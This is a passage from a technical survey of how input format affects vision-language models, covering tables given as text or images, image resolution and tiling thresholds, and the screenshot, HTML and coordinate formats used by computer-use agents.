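Table size probably explains part of this difference. In *RealHiTBench*, GPT-4o averaged 56.5 with text and 42.5 with images on tables under 10,000 tokens, but 30.8 with text and 13.5 with images on tables over 20,000 tokens. Wu and colleagues note that an image of a very large table may be blurred or incomplete. More training on table images could not recover content lost in this way.

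### Chess boards and molecules

Other subjects have their own standard notations for text and images. *SEAM* (2025) tests 21 models on equivalent text and image problems in chess, chemistry, music and graph theory. A chess position, for example, can be written as a string of letters and numbers or shown as a picture of the board. The picture does not show the string, so a model cannot convert one into the other just by reading printed characters.

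The models often did worse with images, and their answers to the two versions agreed fairly rarely. *SEAM* identifies two main sources of error. One is tokenization, which can split text notation in unhelpful places. In standard chess notation, "4k3" means four empty squares, a black king and three more empty squares. A tokenizer might join "k" and "3", so the tokens no longer match the separate parts of the row. The other is misreading diagrams, for example by seeing a piece on the wrong square.

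Agreement is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer to both versions. It is hard to interpret without knowing the model's accuracy. Suppose that a model answers four-option questions with accuracy a on text and b on images. If its errors on the two versions are unrelated and spread evenly over the three wrong options, the expected agreement is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/3

A model with 70% accuracy on text and 50% on images would give matching answers across the two formats 40% of the time by chance (0.35 + 0.05). For a model with 90% accuracy on both, the figure is 81%. An agreement of 60% would be well above chance for the first model and well below it for the second.

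The flip rate is at least as large as the gap between the two accuracies, so the first model's agreement cannot exceed 80%.

Agreement can also exceed the chance level simply because some questions are easier than others. Suppose a model always solves the easy half of a test and guesses on the other half. Its accuracy is 62.5% on both versions, and the formula predicts 44% agreement. The actual agreement would be 62.5%, because the model always agrees with itself on the easy questions and a quarter of the time on the rest. A fair comparison should therefore calculate expected agreement separately for questions of similar difficulty.

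### Giving the model text and an image together

A developer who has both the markup and an image of a table can give the model both. Wu and colleagues tested this with LaTeX:

| Model and task | Text | Image | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, checking facts | 60.3% | 43.4% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o, understanding structure | 63.0% | 42.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, checking facts | 59.1% | 50.4% | 62.0% |
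| Gemini 1.5 Pro, understanding structure | 63.6% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.2-90B, checking facts | 52.1% | 23.8% | 55.6% |
| Llama-3.2-90B, understanding structure | 58.5% | 33.3% | 59.8% |

Giving models both inputs usually raised scores by one to four points over text alone, but it lowered Gemini's score on structure by almost seven points. Some of these tables use background colors to convey information. If the LaTeX versions left the colors out, some of the gains came from extra content rather than from a second format.

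Images can also use many more tokens than text. In *TeleTables*, the average table took 1,224 tokens in HTML and 11,607 as an image. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 85.6% with HTML alone. Adding the image raised the token count more than tenfold, and the model scored 85.2%. With HTML and JSON, it scored 87.4% using 2,117 tokens. For a table with clean markup, a second text version can therefore be more useful than an image and use fewer tokens. Markdown alone used 42% fewer tokens than HTML, and the score was 1.6 points lower.

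### Writing out the structure before answering

Often only an image is available. *DocMark* (CVPR 2025) has the model first transcribe the document into a markup language that suits the document, such as Markdown or HTML, and then answer. Language models usually handle markup well, and the model can choose a language that preserves merged cells when a table has them.

The method works only if the model writes the markup correctly. Ahsan and colleagues tested this skill separately by asking models to reproduce images of tables as markup. They measured how closely the text in the cells matched the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how often software could read the result. For images made from HTML, they found:

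| Model | Cell text: HTML | Cell text: Markdown | Cell text: LaTeX | Readable LaTeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 94% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 76% |

Qwen and GPT-5.2 copied tables almost perfectly into HTML and Markdown but made more errors in LaTeX. Gemini's HTML was readable for only 6% of these images, but for 91% of images made from Markdown. Failing to produce valid code evidently matters as much as misreading the table, so a model that chooses its own markup needs to choose one it writes reliably.

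A model can also write out only the headings. In Wu and colleagues' method, TreeThinker, the model records each heading's text, level and extent, then arranges the headings in a tree. In the farm example, "2024" and "2025" would become branches of "Yield (tonnes)". The model matches words in the question to this tree and uses the relevant part of the table to answer.

TreeThinker raised GPT-4o's accuracy on numerical questions from 38.7% to 53.3% when tables were given as text and from 27.6% to 40.6% when they were given as images. The method also adds several rounds of reasoning, which could account for some of the gain. When Wu and colleagues removed the step that builds the tree, GPT-4o's average score over all tasks fell from 63.3 to 55.3, so the tree seems to help. But the gap between text and images on numerical questions grew slightly, from 11.1 to 12.7 points, perhaps because a tree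 of headings cannot correct numbers that the model misread in the cells.

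## Image size and tiling

Image size affects whether the small print in a large table stays readable. It also determines how preprocessing divides the image and how many visual tokens it produces, which can change a model's answer even when every word is legible.

### Objects that look smaller in testing

*Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron et al., 2019), an early study of size mismatch in image classifiers, showed that standard preprocessing made objects look larger in training than in testing. During training, software cut a random rectangle out of each photograph and resized it to 224 × 224 pixels. The rectangle often covered only part of the photograph, so resizing it magnified the objects inside. During testing, the software resized the whole photograph and kept the central square.

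For a square photograph, the two sizes are related by

object size in testing / object size in training = 1.15σ

where σ is the side of the random crop divided by the side of the photograph, and 1.15 comes from the usual preprocessing settings. Because σ ranges from 0.28 to 1, an object could look as small as a third of its size in training. The average ratio was about 0.80.

Larger test images correct this. By the formula, a test size of about 224/0.80, or 280 pixels, should restore the size that objects had in training. ResNet-50, a common classifier trained at 224 pixels, scored highest near 280, with 78.4% at 288 pixels compared with 77.0% at 224 and 76.6% at 448.

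But larger images create a second mismatch. Before its last layer, the network averages its features over a grid of 7 × 7 cells at 224 pixels, or 14 × 14 at 448. Averages over more cells vary less, so the last layer receives values unlike those it trained on. FixRes corrects this by fine-tuning only the last layer and the normalization layer before the averaging, using images of the test size. At 384 pixels, this raised accuracy from 77.7% to 79.0%. The test images were the same before and after, so the gain came from adapting the network, not from extra detail.

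The adapted network even beat one trained at 384 pixels from the start, presumably because random cropping still magnified the objects when that network was trained. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) later found that combining larger test images with FixRes helped across many models and training datasets.

### Crossing a threshold by one pixel

Early vision-language models such as LLaVA-1.5 resize every image to one size, which keeps the layout constant but discards detail from large images. Most newer models use dynamic resolution, in which the input image's size determines the size at which the model processes it, its tiling and its token grid. These three properties make up the visual configuration.

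The configuration changes in steps as image size changes. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, rounds each side of an image to a multiple of 28 pixels and uses one visual token for each 28 × 28 block. An image 924 pixels wide and 657 high is 33 blocks wide and 23.46 blocks high, which rounds to 23, so the model receives 33 × 23 = 759 visual tokens. An image one pixel taller is 23.5 blocks high, which rounds to 24, so the model receives 792. Preprocessing squeezes the first image to a height of 644 pixels and stretches the second to 672, so most tokens in the second cover a slightly different part of the picture.

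In tiled models, the steps can be larger. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a one-pixel difference in height reduced the number of tiles in MiniCPM-V-4.5 from four to two. The picture showed the number 24 below the name "LOPEZ", and the model's answer changed from 24 to 1.

To test whether such thresholds matter in general, they made two pairs of images from each source image. The images in a crossing pair differ by one pixel in height or width and have different configurations. The images in a control pair also differ by one pixel, but have the same configuration. The boundary excess is

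boundary excess = flip rate of crossing pairs − flip rate of control pairs

The excess averaged 5.59 points over seven models and four benchmarks. It would be about zero if the changed pixels alone caused the flips. The excess was smallest for everyday photographs (3.84 points) and largest for scanned documents (7.32 points).

The excess was positive in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and benchmark, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 19 of them. The largest average, 10.47 points for InternVL3-8B, is the least certain because it is based on only 22 to 95 questions per benchmark. Without that model, the overall average is 4.8 points.

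### One image in two configurations

A crossing pair changes both the image and the configuration. To separate the two effects, Lin and colleagues processed both images in each of two configurations, "low" (fewer tokens or tiles) and "high" (more). They could then change either the image or the configuration while holding the other fixed. In all four models they tested this way, changing the configuration caused more flips than changing the image, by 3.56 to 7.93 points.

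A configuration still combines detail with layout, since a picture spread over more tiles usually reaches the encoder at a larger size. A further comparison helps to separate these two. Normally each image in a crossing pair gets its own configuration. The table shows what happened when both got the same one:

| Model | Shared configuration | Change in flip rate | Change in accuracy | Change in visual tokens |
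|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Low | −3.32 points | −0.34 points | −3.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | High | −4.05 | −0.02 | +3.4% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | Low | −4.83 | −2.66 | −37.6% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | High | −7.03 | +3.03 | +37.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Low | −6.49 | −2.37 | −24.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | High | −6.74 | +2.00 | +24.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | Low | −9.03 | −0.43 | −44.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | High | −7.38 | +0.70 | +44.2% |

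MiniCPM and LLaVA-NeXT scored 4 to 6 points higher in the high configuration than in the low one, as expected if extra detail helps. At least 3.56% of Qwen3-VL's answers flipped between its two configurations, even though the two differ by only about 7% in tokens. Its accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, so the flips must have gone almost equally in both directions, which a loss of detail cannot explain.

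The model's own preprocessing selects both configurations for ordinary images, so the model has probably trained on both. These flips therefore look more like instability between two familiar formats than a mismatch between training and inference. Sharing a configuration makes answers more consistent, but it did not make Qwen3-VL's answers more accurate.

### Wrong answers about readable text

Lin and colleagues then examined 300 errors that disappeared when they changed the configuration and kept the image fixed, to see whether the original configuration had made the relevant text unreadable. They gave the model the same visual tokens and told it which text to read, describing the field or its location where necessary. The model transcribed the text completely in 178 cases (59.3%), so the information had reached the language model, which had failed to use it. In the other 122 cases, lost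 detail remains a possible cause.

An attention-blocking test on LLaVA-NeXT shows more of what went wrong. The researchers stopped the text tokens from attending to the visual tokens of the region that contained the answer. As a control, they blocked the same number of visual tokens elsewhere. The table shows how often blocking the answer region changed an answer or spoiled a transcription, after subtracting the effect of the control:

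| Configuration | Answering the original question | Reading when told what to read |
|---|---|---|
| The one that gave the correct answer | 82.1% | 71.8% |
| The one that gave the wrong answer | 38.5% | 74.4% |

The drop from 82.1% to 38.5% is partly expected, because a wrong answer often comes from elsewhere in the picture. The more informative right-hand column shows that the model relied on the region about equally in both configurations when told what to read.

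A second measure uses probabilities. Let d be the amount by which blocking the answer region lowers the average log-probability of the model's original output, beyond the effect of the control. The researchers computed

J = (d for correct answers − d for wrong answers) − (d for reading in the correct configuration − d for reading in the wrong one)

A positive J means the configuration affects the use of the region more during answering than during reading. For the most important part of the output, J was 1.60, with a 95% interval of 0.84 to 2.41. Both results come from one model, chosen because its tokens are easy to match to places in the image.

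If the model can read the text but doesn't use it, extra guidance should correct many of the errors. The researchers tried several kinds in turn on the 178 readable cases:

| Help added | Errors corrected so far |
|---|---|
| Asking the model to check its answer | 18.5% |
| Pointing to the relevant field or place | 36.5% |
| Having the model transcribe or describe the image, then answer | 82.6% |
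| Selecting the most useful part of the model's own text | 97.2% |

The last step can't be applied in normal use because it needs human annotations or reference values to select the text. Even the 82.6% includes hints based on annotations. An error also counts as corrected if any method tried so far corrected it, so neither figure is the success rate of a single procedure. The researchers tested the methods only on known errors, so it is unknown how many correct answers the same guidance would make wrong. Still, asking a model to transcribe an image before answering is easy to try, and it accounted for the largest group of corrections.

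### Padding and enlargement

Larger changes in size can take a model outside the range of layouts it trained on. Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions from five benchmarks. They enlarged each image by interpolation, which adds pixels but no new detail, or placed it unchanged on a larger white canvas. Some canvases were larger in both directions, and others were larger in only one, which made them long and narrow.

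Their main measure considers only questions that the model answered correctly with the original image. It is the average share of those answers that stayed correct as the image or canvas grew. For images centered on the canvas, some of the results were:

| Model | Padded in one direction | Padded in both directions | Enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.8% | 87.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 86.6% | 68.3% |
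| Llama-3.2-11B | 56.9% | 71.9% | 77.7% |
| Pixtral-12B | 52.1% | 70.7% | 89.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.3% | 67.3% | 75.1% |

Padding in both directions did less harm than padding in one for every model except LLaVA-1.5, even though it adds more blank tokens. This suggests that, for those other models, the harm doesn't come mainly from blank tokens drawing attention away from the picture.

Schild and de Melo attribute this to position encodings, which mark the row and column each visual token came from. A long, narrow canvas can produce row or column positions well beyond those common in training. This would be a true format mismatch, and training on images of more varied shapes should reduce it. As possible support, they note that Qwen2.5-VL tolerates one-directional padding better than Qwen2-VL.

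The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. In tiled models, a long canvas also changes the arrangement of tiles, and preprocessing may shrink the picture to make it fit. LLaVA-1.5 uses one fixed image size, so padding in both directions may have hurt it more just because it left the picture smaller. Changing the position encodings while keeping the visual tokens the same would be a better test.

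White space seems harmless in itself. On a set of high-resolution images, all the models did better when white replaced everything irrelevant to the question. But that change also removes distracting objects, and that benefit could hide a small harm from the white space.

Models also usually did better with the picture in the center of the canvas than in the top-left corner, even though the corner keeps the original patch boundaries in models that don't resize. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so this may be another effect of familiarity.

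A model can be robust to one kind of size change but not another. Pixtral and Qwen3-VL-8B have opposite weaknesses. Pixtral kept 89.0% of its correct answers after enlargement but only 52.1% after one-directional padding, while Qwen3-VL-8B lost far more from enlargement. Schild and de Melo suggest that Qwen3-VL-8B may have become too dependent on a narrow range of detail per token.

The changes also corrected 29 to 49% of originally wrong answers, depending on the model and the type of change. The researchers conclude that many benchmark errors come from how models process images rather than from a lack of ability. Chance could account for many of these corrections, since some questions offer only a few possible answers. Llama-3.2-11B got about half the questions wrong at first, but only 11.4% wrong in every version. A model guessing independently among four options would be right at least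 once in ten tries 94% of the time.

### Lost detail

Reducing an image far enough destroys information that no choice of layout can recover. *Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 1,200 questions, with the images reduced to 12 sizes, from 1344 pixels on the longer side down to 112. Based on straight lines fitted to the scores, going from the smallest size to the largest raised accuracy by about 46 points on reading text but only 2 on questions about the overall scene. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) shows that resizing can even turn different images into exactly the same model input.

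Li and colleagues measure instability by adding up the changes in accuracy between neighboring image sizes, whether up or down. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest total, 29.9 points, and they conclude that models that process images at their original size are accurate but less robust than tiled ones. But this measure also counts gains from extra detail as instability, and most of Qwen2.5-VL's total was improvement. Its accuracy rose from 36.2% at the smallest size to 59.9% at the largest, and its drops along the way added up to only 3.1 points.

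To separate detail from the number of tokens, the researchers took small images and either padded them or enlarged them with super-resolution, in which another model adds plausible detail. The baseline scores match those of Qwen2.5-VL:

| Original size | Unchanged | Padded to double size | Super-resolution to double size | Real image at double size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 44.5% | 44.8% | 47.3% | 53.2% |
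| 448 pixels | 53.2% | 55.3% | 55.8% | 59.8% |

For the 224-pixel images, padding closed almost none of the gap to real images of twice the size, and super-resolution closed about a third, so most of the loss came from missing detail. For the 448-pixel images, padding did nearly as well as super-resolution, with a difference of only about six questions. Padding cannot restore detail, so some of the gain must come from the changed layout or token count. Images padded to 1344 pixels scored slightly below the originals, so more padding was not always better.

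The comparison does not include images enlarged by ordinary interpolation, so it is unclear whether super-resolution helps because it adds detail or because the picture itself receives more tokens.

### A large drop from enlargement

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 kinds of alteration to images from two benchmarks. On MMBench, a general test of perception and reasoning, enlarging images sixfold lowered the scores of the nine models in the main comparison by 26 to 34 points. This is the largest reported loss from a change of size, but it is hard to interpret. Strong JPEG compression lowered the scores of the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models by less than one point on average, although Feng and colleagues found that even mild compression can change how models rank on images with markers.

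Saxena and colleagues suggest that enlarging an image by interpolation gives its patches statistics unfamiliar to the encoder. Each patch is smoother and contains a smaller piece of the scene, so the encoder may have seen few like it in training. The researchers tested only models that were already trained, so this remains a hypothesis.

There are reasons to doubt that a format shift explains the drop on enlarged images. InternVL's tile grid should undo much of the enlargement, yet the InternVL3.5 models lost about 31 points. Reducing images to 15% of their size, which destroys much of the detail, lowered scores by only 5 to 10 points on average in each model family. The software may have cropped the enlarged images back to their original dimensions, removing part of the scene. Saxena and colleagues don't state whether it did. If it did, most of the drop reflects missing content rather than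 a format shift.

Turning an image upside down is a clearer case of unfamiliar layout because it keeps every pixel. It lowered the models' scores by 10.3 points on average, more than most of the strongest blurs, noises and color changes did. As with tilted photographs, some of that loss is legitimate because the correct answer can change.

### Training on mixed sizes

Training on many image sizes should help if part of the problem is unfamiliar layout. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on spatial reasoning questions with images of mixed sizes. Average accuracy on the related part of their benchmark rose from 45.4% to 60.7%. Their relative measure of instability, total change divided by average accuracy, fell from 0.539 to 0.478. They conclude that the model became more robust.

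The ratio fell only because accuracy rose. Multiplying each ratio by its accuracy gives a total change of about 24 points before training and 29 after, so accuracy varied slightly more between sizes after training. Over all tasks, the total change was nearly the same, at 22.4 points before training and 22.0 after.

The original model had no additional training on spatial questions, so comparing it with the fine-tuned one cannot show whether the mixture of image sizes had any effect. The two-by-two design, with one copy trained on small images and another on large ones, each tested on both sizes, would measure how much a size mismatch hurts performance. Making the large images by interpolating the small ones would keep the detail equal, so that only the layout differed.

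## Screenshots and page code in computer-use models

Models that operate a computer often work with screenshots larger than the images they trained on. The model reads the state of the screen and replies with an action, such as a click or typed text. Software carries out the action and sends back the new state, and together the model and software form an agent. The software can also describe the screen in text, so the same page can reach the model in several formats.

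### Inputs and targets

A page's HTML contains its text, links and buttons, along with a lot of code for layout. Browsers also provide an accessibility tree, a shorter list of the page's elements meant for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people. Each entry gives an element's role, such as "button", and its label. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a form field for a weight takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of the tree. Agents can also take screenshots as input, and many combine them with the HTML or the tree.

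Switching a model's inputs is rarely a pure format shift, because the inputs don't contain quite the same information. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that page code can include a button below the visible part of the page, while a model with only a screenshot has to scroll down to find it. According to *Region4Web* (2026), the tree gives weaker clues when a page draws its content as a picture on a canvas, or when the code doesn't mark what each element is for. Even two versions of the same tree can differ. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), the detailed version shows that the button "All Store Views" opens a menu, while the simple version lists only the button.

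The model can identify its target by element number or by coordinates. If the input labels each element with a number, the model can reply "click 12", and the software looks up element 12 in its list. Otherwise the model replies with coordinates, such as (523, 217), and the software clicks there. An element number still works after the button moves, as long as the list is correct. Coordinates work on anything visible, but the model has to write them precisely and in the convention the software uses.

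### The same tasks with different inputs

Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TimeWarp*, built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs from different eras of the web. They tested three vision-language models on the same tasks with four kinds of input. The average success rates over the six designs were:

| Model | HTML | Accessibility tree | Screenshot with numbered elements | Plain screenshot |
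|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 24.3% | 23.0% | 11.9% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 12.6% | 12.8% | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15.3% | 18.3% | 11.0% | 8.8% |

All three models did better with text. Numbering the elements in screenshots raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score to 11.9%, so poor vision probably doesn't fully explain Qwen's near-zero scores on plain screenshots. The numbers presumably let the model choose a target without writing coordinates, so mismatched coordinate conventions may be part of the problem.

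Ishmam and Marino conclude that agents with visual input are more vulnerable to redesigns. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B support this, with a gap between its best and worst designs of 18.8 points with numbered screenshots and 7.4 with HTML. The results for Gemma don't, because its gap was 7.4 points with numbered screenshots, 7.2 with HTML and only 2.6 with plain screenshots.

The best input also depends on the model. *Read More, Think More* (2026) reports that when HTML replaces the accessibility tree, performance tends to drop more for smaller models than for larger ones from the same family. Adding screenshots to the tree helps the more capable models most. Models also use HTML better when they can reason at greater length, which suggests that part of the difficulty with HTML is finding the relevant lines among many others.

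None of these experiments trains one copy of a model on screenshots and another on page code, then tests both copies on both inputs, so it is still unknown how much a mismatch lowers performance.

### Training on one page design

*TimeWarp* does include a full two-by-two design for a different change. Ishmam and Marino fine-tuned text-only models on accessibility trees from a single page design and tested them on the others. The table compares the oldest design with a modern one. The last column applies the formula for mismatch cost:

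| Model | Trained on old: tested on old / modern | Trained on modern: tested on old / modern | Mismatch cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23.0% / 9.7% | 13.6% / 20.1% | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 14.6% / 9.7% | 14.9% / 18.4% | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.1% / 7.1% | 13.6% / 14.6% | 6.0 |

A mismatch between training and test formats lowers scores for all three models. The test format itself has a smaller effect, with scores 0.7 to 5.0 points higher on the old design, whose code is simpler. Qwen3-4B scored 18.8% on the modern design before any fine-tuning, and training on the old design roughly halved that score.

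The two designs differ in workflow as well as format. The modern shop has pop-up advertisements, and some old pages put the search box at the bottom, so a model may learn a procedure that no longer works when the design changes. These workflow differences cause some of the performance drop from the mismatch.

Training on five designs and testing on the sixth gave success rates of 26.2% to 29.7%, compared with 11.7% to 17.8% after training on just the old or the modern design. Five designs also supply about five times as many training examples, so the higher rates may not be due to variety alone. Qwen3-4B Thinking did slightly worse on the sixth design after training on the other five (27.9%) than it did with no training (29.5%).

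### Zoom, style and smaller text

A test with a single click avoids differences in workflow. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, took 390 steps from recorded web tasks and rendered each saved page in four variants:

- The original page.
- A new style, with a different visual theme and the buttons in a different order.
- The page at 70% zoom, as if the user had pressed the browser's zoom-out key.
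- Smaller text, at about 80% of its original size, with the layout kept.

Each page came with two instructions. The direct instruction names the target, as in "Click on 'Submit' button". The relational instruction gives the target's position relative to the nearest other element that a user can click or type in, as in "Click on the button above 'Email'". Reviewers kept a step only if its target was clear in all four variants.

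The three models come from one line of development. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained heavily on interfaces, and GTA1-7B is UI-TARS-1.5 trained further with reinforcement learning that rewards clicks on the right element. Each model answered in its own output format, which avoids an obvious source of coordinate errors. The table gives the share of clicks that landed inside the target, averaged over runs with and without written reasoning, and a negative drop means that this share rose.

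| Model and instruction | Original page | Drop at 70% zoom | Drop with new style | Drop with smaller text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, direct | 86.9% | 3.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, relational | 45.0% | 4.9 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5, direct | 91.0% | 6.2 | 2.4 | −0.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5, relational | 35.0% | 5.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GTA1, direct | 92.8% | 3.6 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| GTA1, relational | 65.8% | 7.9 | −0.3 | 1.8 |

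Only zoom consistently lowered accuracy, with significant drops in nine of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and reasoning mode, compared with one for style and none for smaller text. Yet zoom and style flipped almost the same share of clicks between correct and incorrect, at 15.5% and 14.9%. Zoom turned 485 correct clicks into misses and 241 misses into correct clicks. Style changed 378 and 320 clicks in those directions, so most of its flips canceled out in overall accuracy.

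Wang and colleagues attribute the zoom result to the models memorizing where elements usually appear at normal scale. They cite clicks that landed where the target had been before the zoom. Smaller targets are another likely cause. At 70% zoom, a 100 × 30 pixel button shrinks to 70 × 21, less than half its area, so a click 12 pixels above the center hits the original button but misses the smaller one. Zooming out can also bring more of the page into view, which adds wrong elements to click on. Both problems would affect even a model trained on many zoomed pages.

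### Relational instructions after interface training

Relational instructions lowered accuracy on the original pages by 27 to 56 points, far more than any visual change. They change the task as well as the format, because the model has to find the landmark, work out the direction and then choose a second element, whereas a direct instruction often quotes the words on the target.

UI-TARS-1.5 trained on roughly 50 billion tokens of interface data, including 18.4 million labeled elements. It beat its base model, Qwen2.5-VL, on direct instructions but, surprisingly, scored lower on relational ones (35.0% compared with 45.0%). The 95% intervals for the relational scores don't overlap (30.4 to 39.7% and 40.1 to 49.9%), so the choice of test pages is unlikely to explain the gap.

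Wang and colleagues suspect the training method, because supervised fine-tuning rewards the model for reproducing the tokens of a correct answer and gives no direct feedback about spatial relations. The content of the training examples could matter as much. If most of them named the target, the model could succeed by finding matching text, much as the grounding-only copy in *AgroGround* could succeed by copying a disease name. When an instruction instead describes the target by its position relative to a named landmark, matching text would lead the model to click the landmark. In one published error that fits this explanation, UI-TARS-1.5 was asked to click the "First Name" text box and clicked the label above it. Counting how many relational errors land on the named landmark would be a good test.

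UI-TARS-1.5 retained some spatial ability. Without written reasoning, it scored 63.3 points lower on relational instructions than on direct ones, and with reasoning the gap narrowed to 48.7 points. GTA1, which is built on UI-TARS-1.5, reached 65.8%.

Reasoning made GTA1 worse in every condition, even on relational instructions. This could be because the prompt didn't match its training. GTA1 was trained to output only coordinates and has no reasoning template of its own, so the researchers adapted one from UI-TARS-1.5.

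### What fine-tuning failed to repair

If unfamiliar zoom levels caused the drop, training on zoomed pages should reduce it. Wang and colleagues tried this on UI-TARS-1.5 with a small form of LoRA that trains 0.042% of the parameters. They also tried examples from five existing interface datasets. Accuracy here is the average over both kinds of instruction:

| Training examples | Accuracy on original pages | Drop at 70% zoom, direct | Drop at 70% zoom, relational |
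|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| 6,500 with zoom or smaller text | 63.1% | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| 6,500 with all three changes | 63.1% | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 25,000, mostly changed pages, three passes | 61.4% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| 25,000 from existing datasets | 62.9% | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The drop under zoom hardly changed. With 6,500 examples, the average fell by only 0.2 points, though Wang and colleagues describe the training as harmful. The harm is clearer in the longest run, which also lost about six points on the desktop part of ScreenSpot-v2, a standard test of finding interface elements.

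The result is some evidence against unfamiliarity as the cause of the zoom drop, though the training may have been too limited to change how the model handles scale. The training data also left out hard cases, because the researchers kept only examples that a larger model had solved.

GTA1's reinforcement learning used the same five existing datasets and starting model as the run in the last row of the table. GTA1 averaged 79.3% on the original pages, so training on those datasets can produce a large improvement. The two runs differ in training method and probably amount of training, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning alone caused the difference in scores.

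### From patch position to pixel number

Larger screens create a related problem. Each visual token carries the row and column index of its patch, which the model has to convert into pixel coordinates. It learns this conversion from examples, so a screen wider than any in training has column indices that the model has never had to convert.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping*, give the model a ruler. They insert extra tokens, called RULER tokens, before the image. Each one contains a pixel number and has the same position index as the patch that starts at that pixel. With patches of 28 pixels and a RULER token at every eighth patch, the tokens read 0, 224, 448, 672 and so on. Suppose the target is at x = 523, in the column with index 18. The intended procedure is:

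1. The model finds the patch that contains the target.
2. It looks for the RULER token with the nearest position index at or below 18, which is 16.
3. It copies that token's value, 448.
4. It adds the remaining distance: two patches (56 pixels) plus 19 pixels within the patch, or 75.
5. It writes 523.

The amount to add is always less than 8 × 28 = 224 pixels, however wide the screen is. Without the ruler, the model has to produce the entire number from the index. Patches are square and both axes start from the same index, so one ruler works for both width and height. A screen 3840 pixels wide needs only 18 extra tokens.

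The researchers trained on screenshots of websites and tested on ScreenSpot-Pro, which has 1,581 tasks in professional desktop software, on screens larger than those in training. Qwen2.5-VL scored 37.2% when fine-tuned with the ruler and 34.6% when fine-tuned without it, a gain of 2.6 points. The researchers report a larger rise, from 31.1% to 37.2%, because they compare against UGround-V1-7B, a different model trained on the same dataset. In a second model, which they built from a separate image encoder and language model, the ruler added 2.7 points.

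On the original ScreenSpot test, which has smaller screens, the ruler added 0.9 and 0.3 points. The explanation predicts a larger gain on larger screens, but ScreenSpot-Pro also has unfamiliar software and much more room for improvement, so screen size may not be the only reason. Showing the same screenshots at several sizes would isolate the effect of screen size.

The scores also can't show whether the model copies and adds. If it does, closer spacing should make the sums easier, but changing the spacing had no consistent effect on accuracy.

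### Selecting patches without writing numbers

*GUI-Actor* (2025) removes the conversion from the model's task. In place of coordinates, the model writes a special token. An added component compares that token's internal vector, z, with a vector zᵢ for each patch and gives the patch a weight

aᵢ = exp(z·zᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(z·zⱼ/√d)

where d is the length of the vectors and the weights add up to 1. The patches with the highest weights show where to click.

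The training target is also less strict. If a button overlaps six patches, each has a target weight of 1/6. A model that writes coordinates usually learns from a single point, so training penalizes it for writing 899 instead of 898 even if both pixels are on the button.

The researchers trained GUI-Actor and two coordinate-writing versions of Qwen2-VL-7B on the same data:

| Output | ScreenSpot | ScreenSpot-Pro |
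|---|---|---|
| Patches (GUI-Actor) | 88.3% | 40.7% |
| Coordinates of a point | 85.1% | 15.6% |
| Coordinates of a box | 84.4% | 13.8% |

Patches beat point coordinates by 3.2 points on ordinary screens and by 25.1 on large, unfamiliar ones. Two other coordinate-writing models that start from Qwen2-VL, UGround-V1-7B and UI-TARS-7B, did better after training on other data, scoring 31.1% and 35.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro. The coordinate-writing versions compared here scored higher on ScreenSpot-Pro earlier in their training, so stopping sooner would have narrowed the gap.

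A version with the original model frozen gives clearer evidence that the output format matters. Training only the new parts, about 103 million parameters, gave scores of 73.5% on ScreenSpot and 22.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro. The unmodified Qwen2-VL-7B, which writes coordinates, scored 55.3% and 1.6%. The frozen model must already have contained much of the information needed to find the targets, but did not use it well when writing coordinates.

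GUI-Actor can also propose several regions at once. A second model then receives the screenshot with a red circle drawn on one region at a time and judges whether that region fits the instruction. This raised the score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 40.7% to 44.2%.

GUI-Actor scored 44.6% with Qwen2.5-VL as its base and without the second model, while RULER scored 37.2%. The two were trained on different data, and RULER's came only from websites. RULER also makes a smaller change, because the model still outputs ordinary numbers that existing software can read.

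### Coordinates and elements under visual noise

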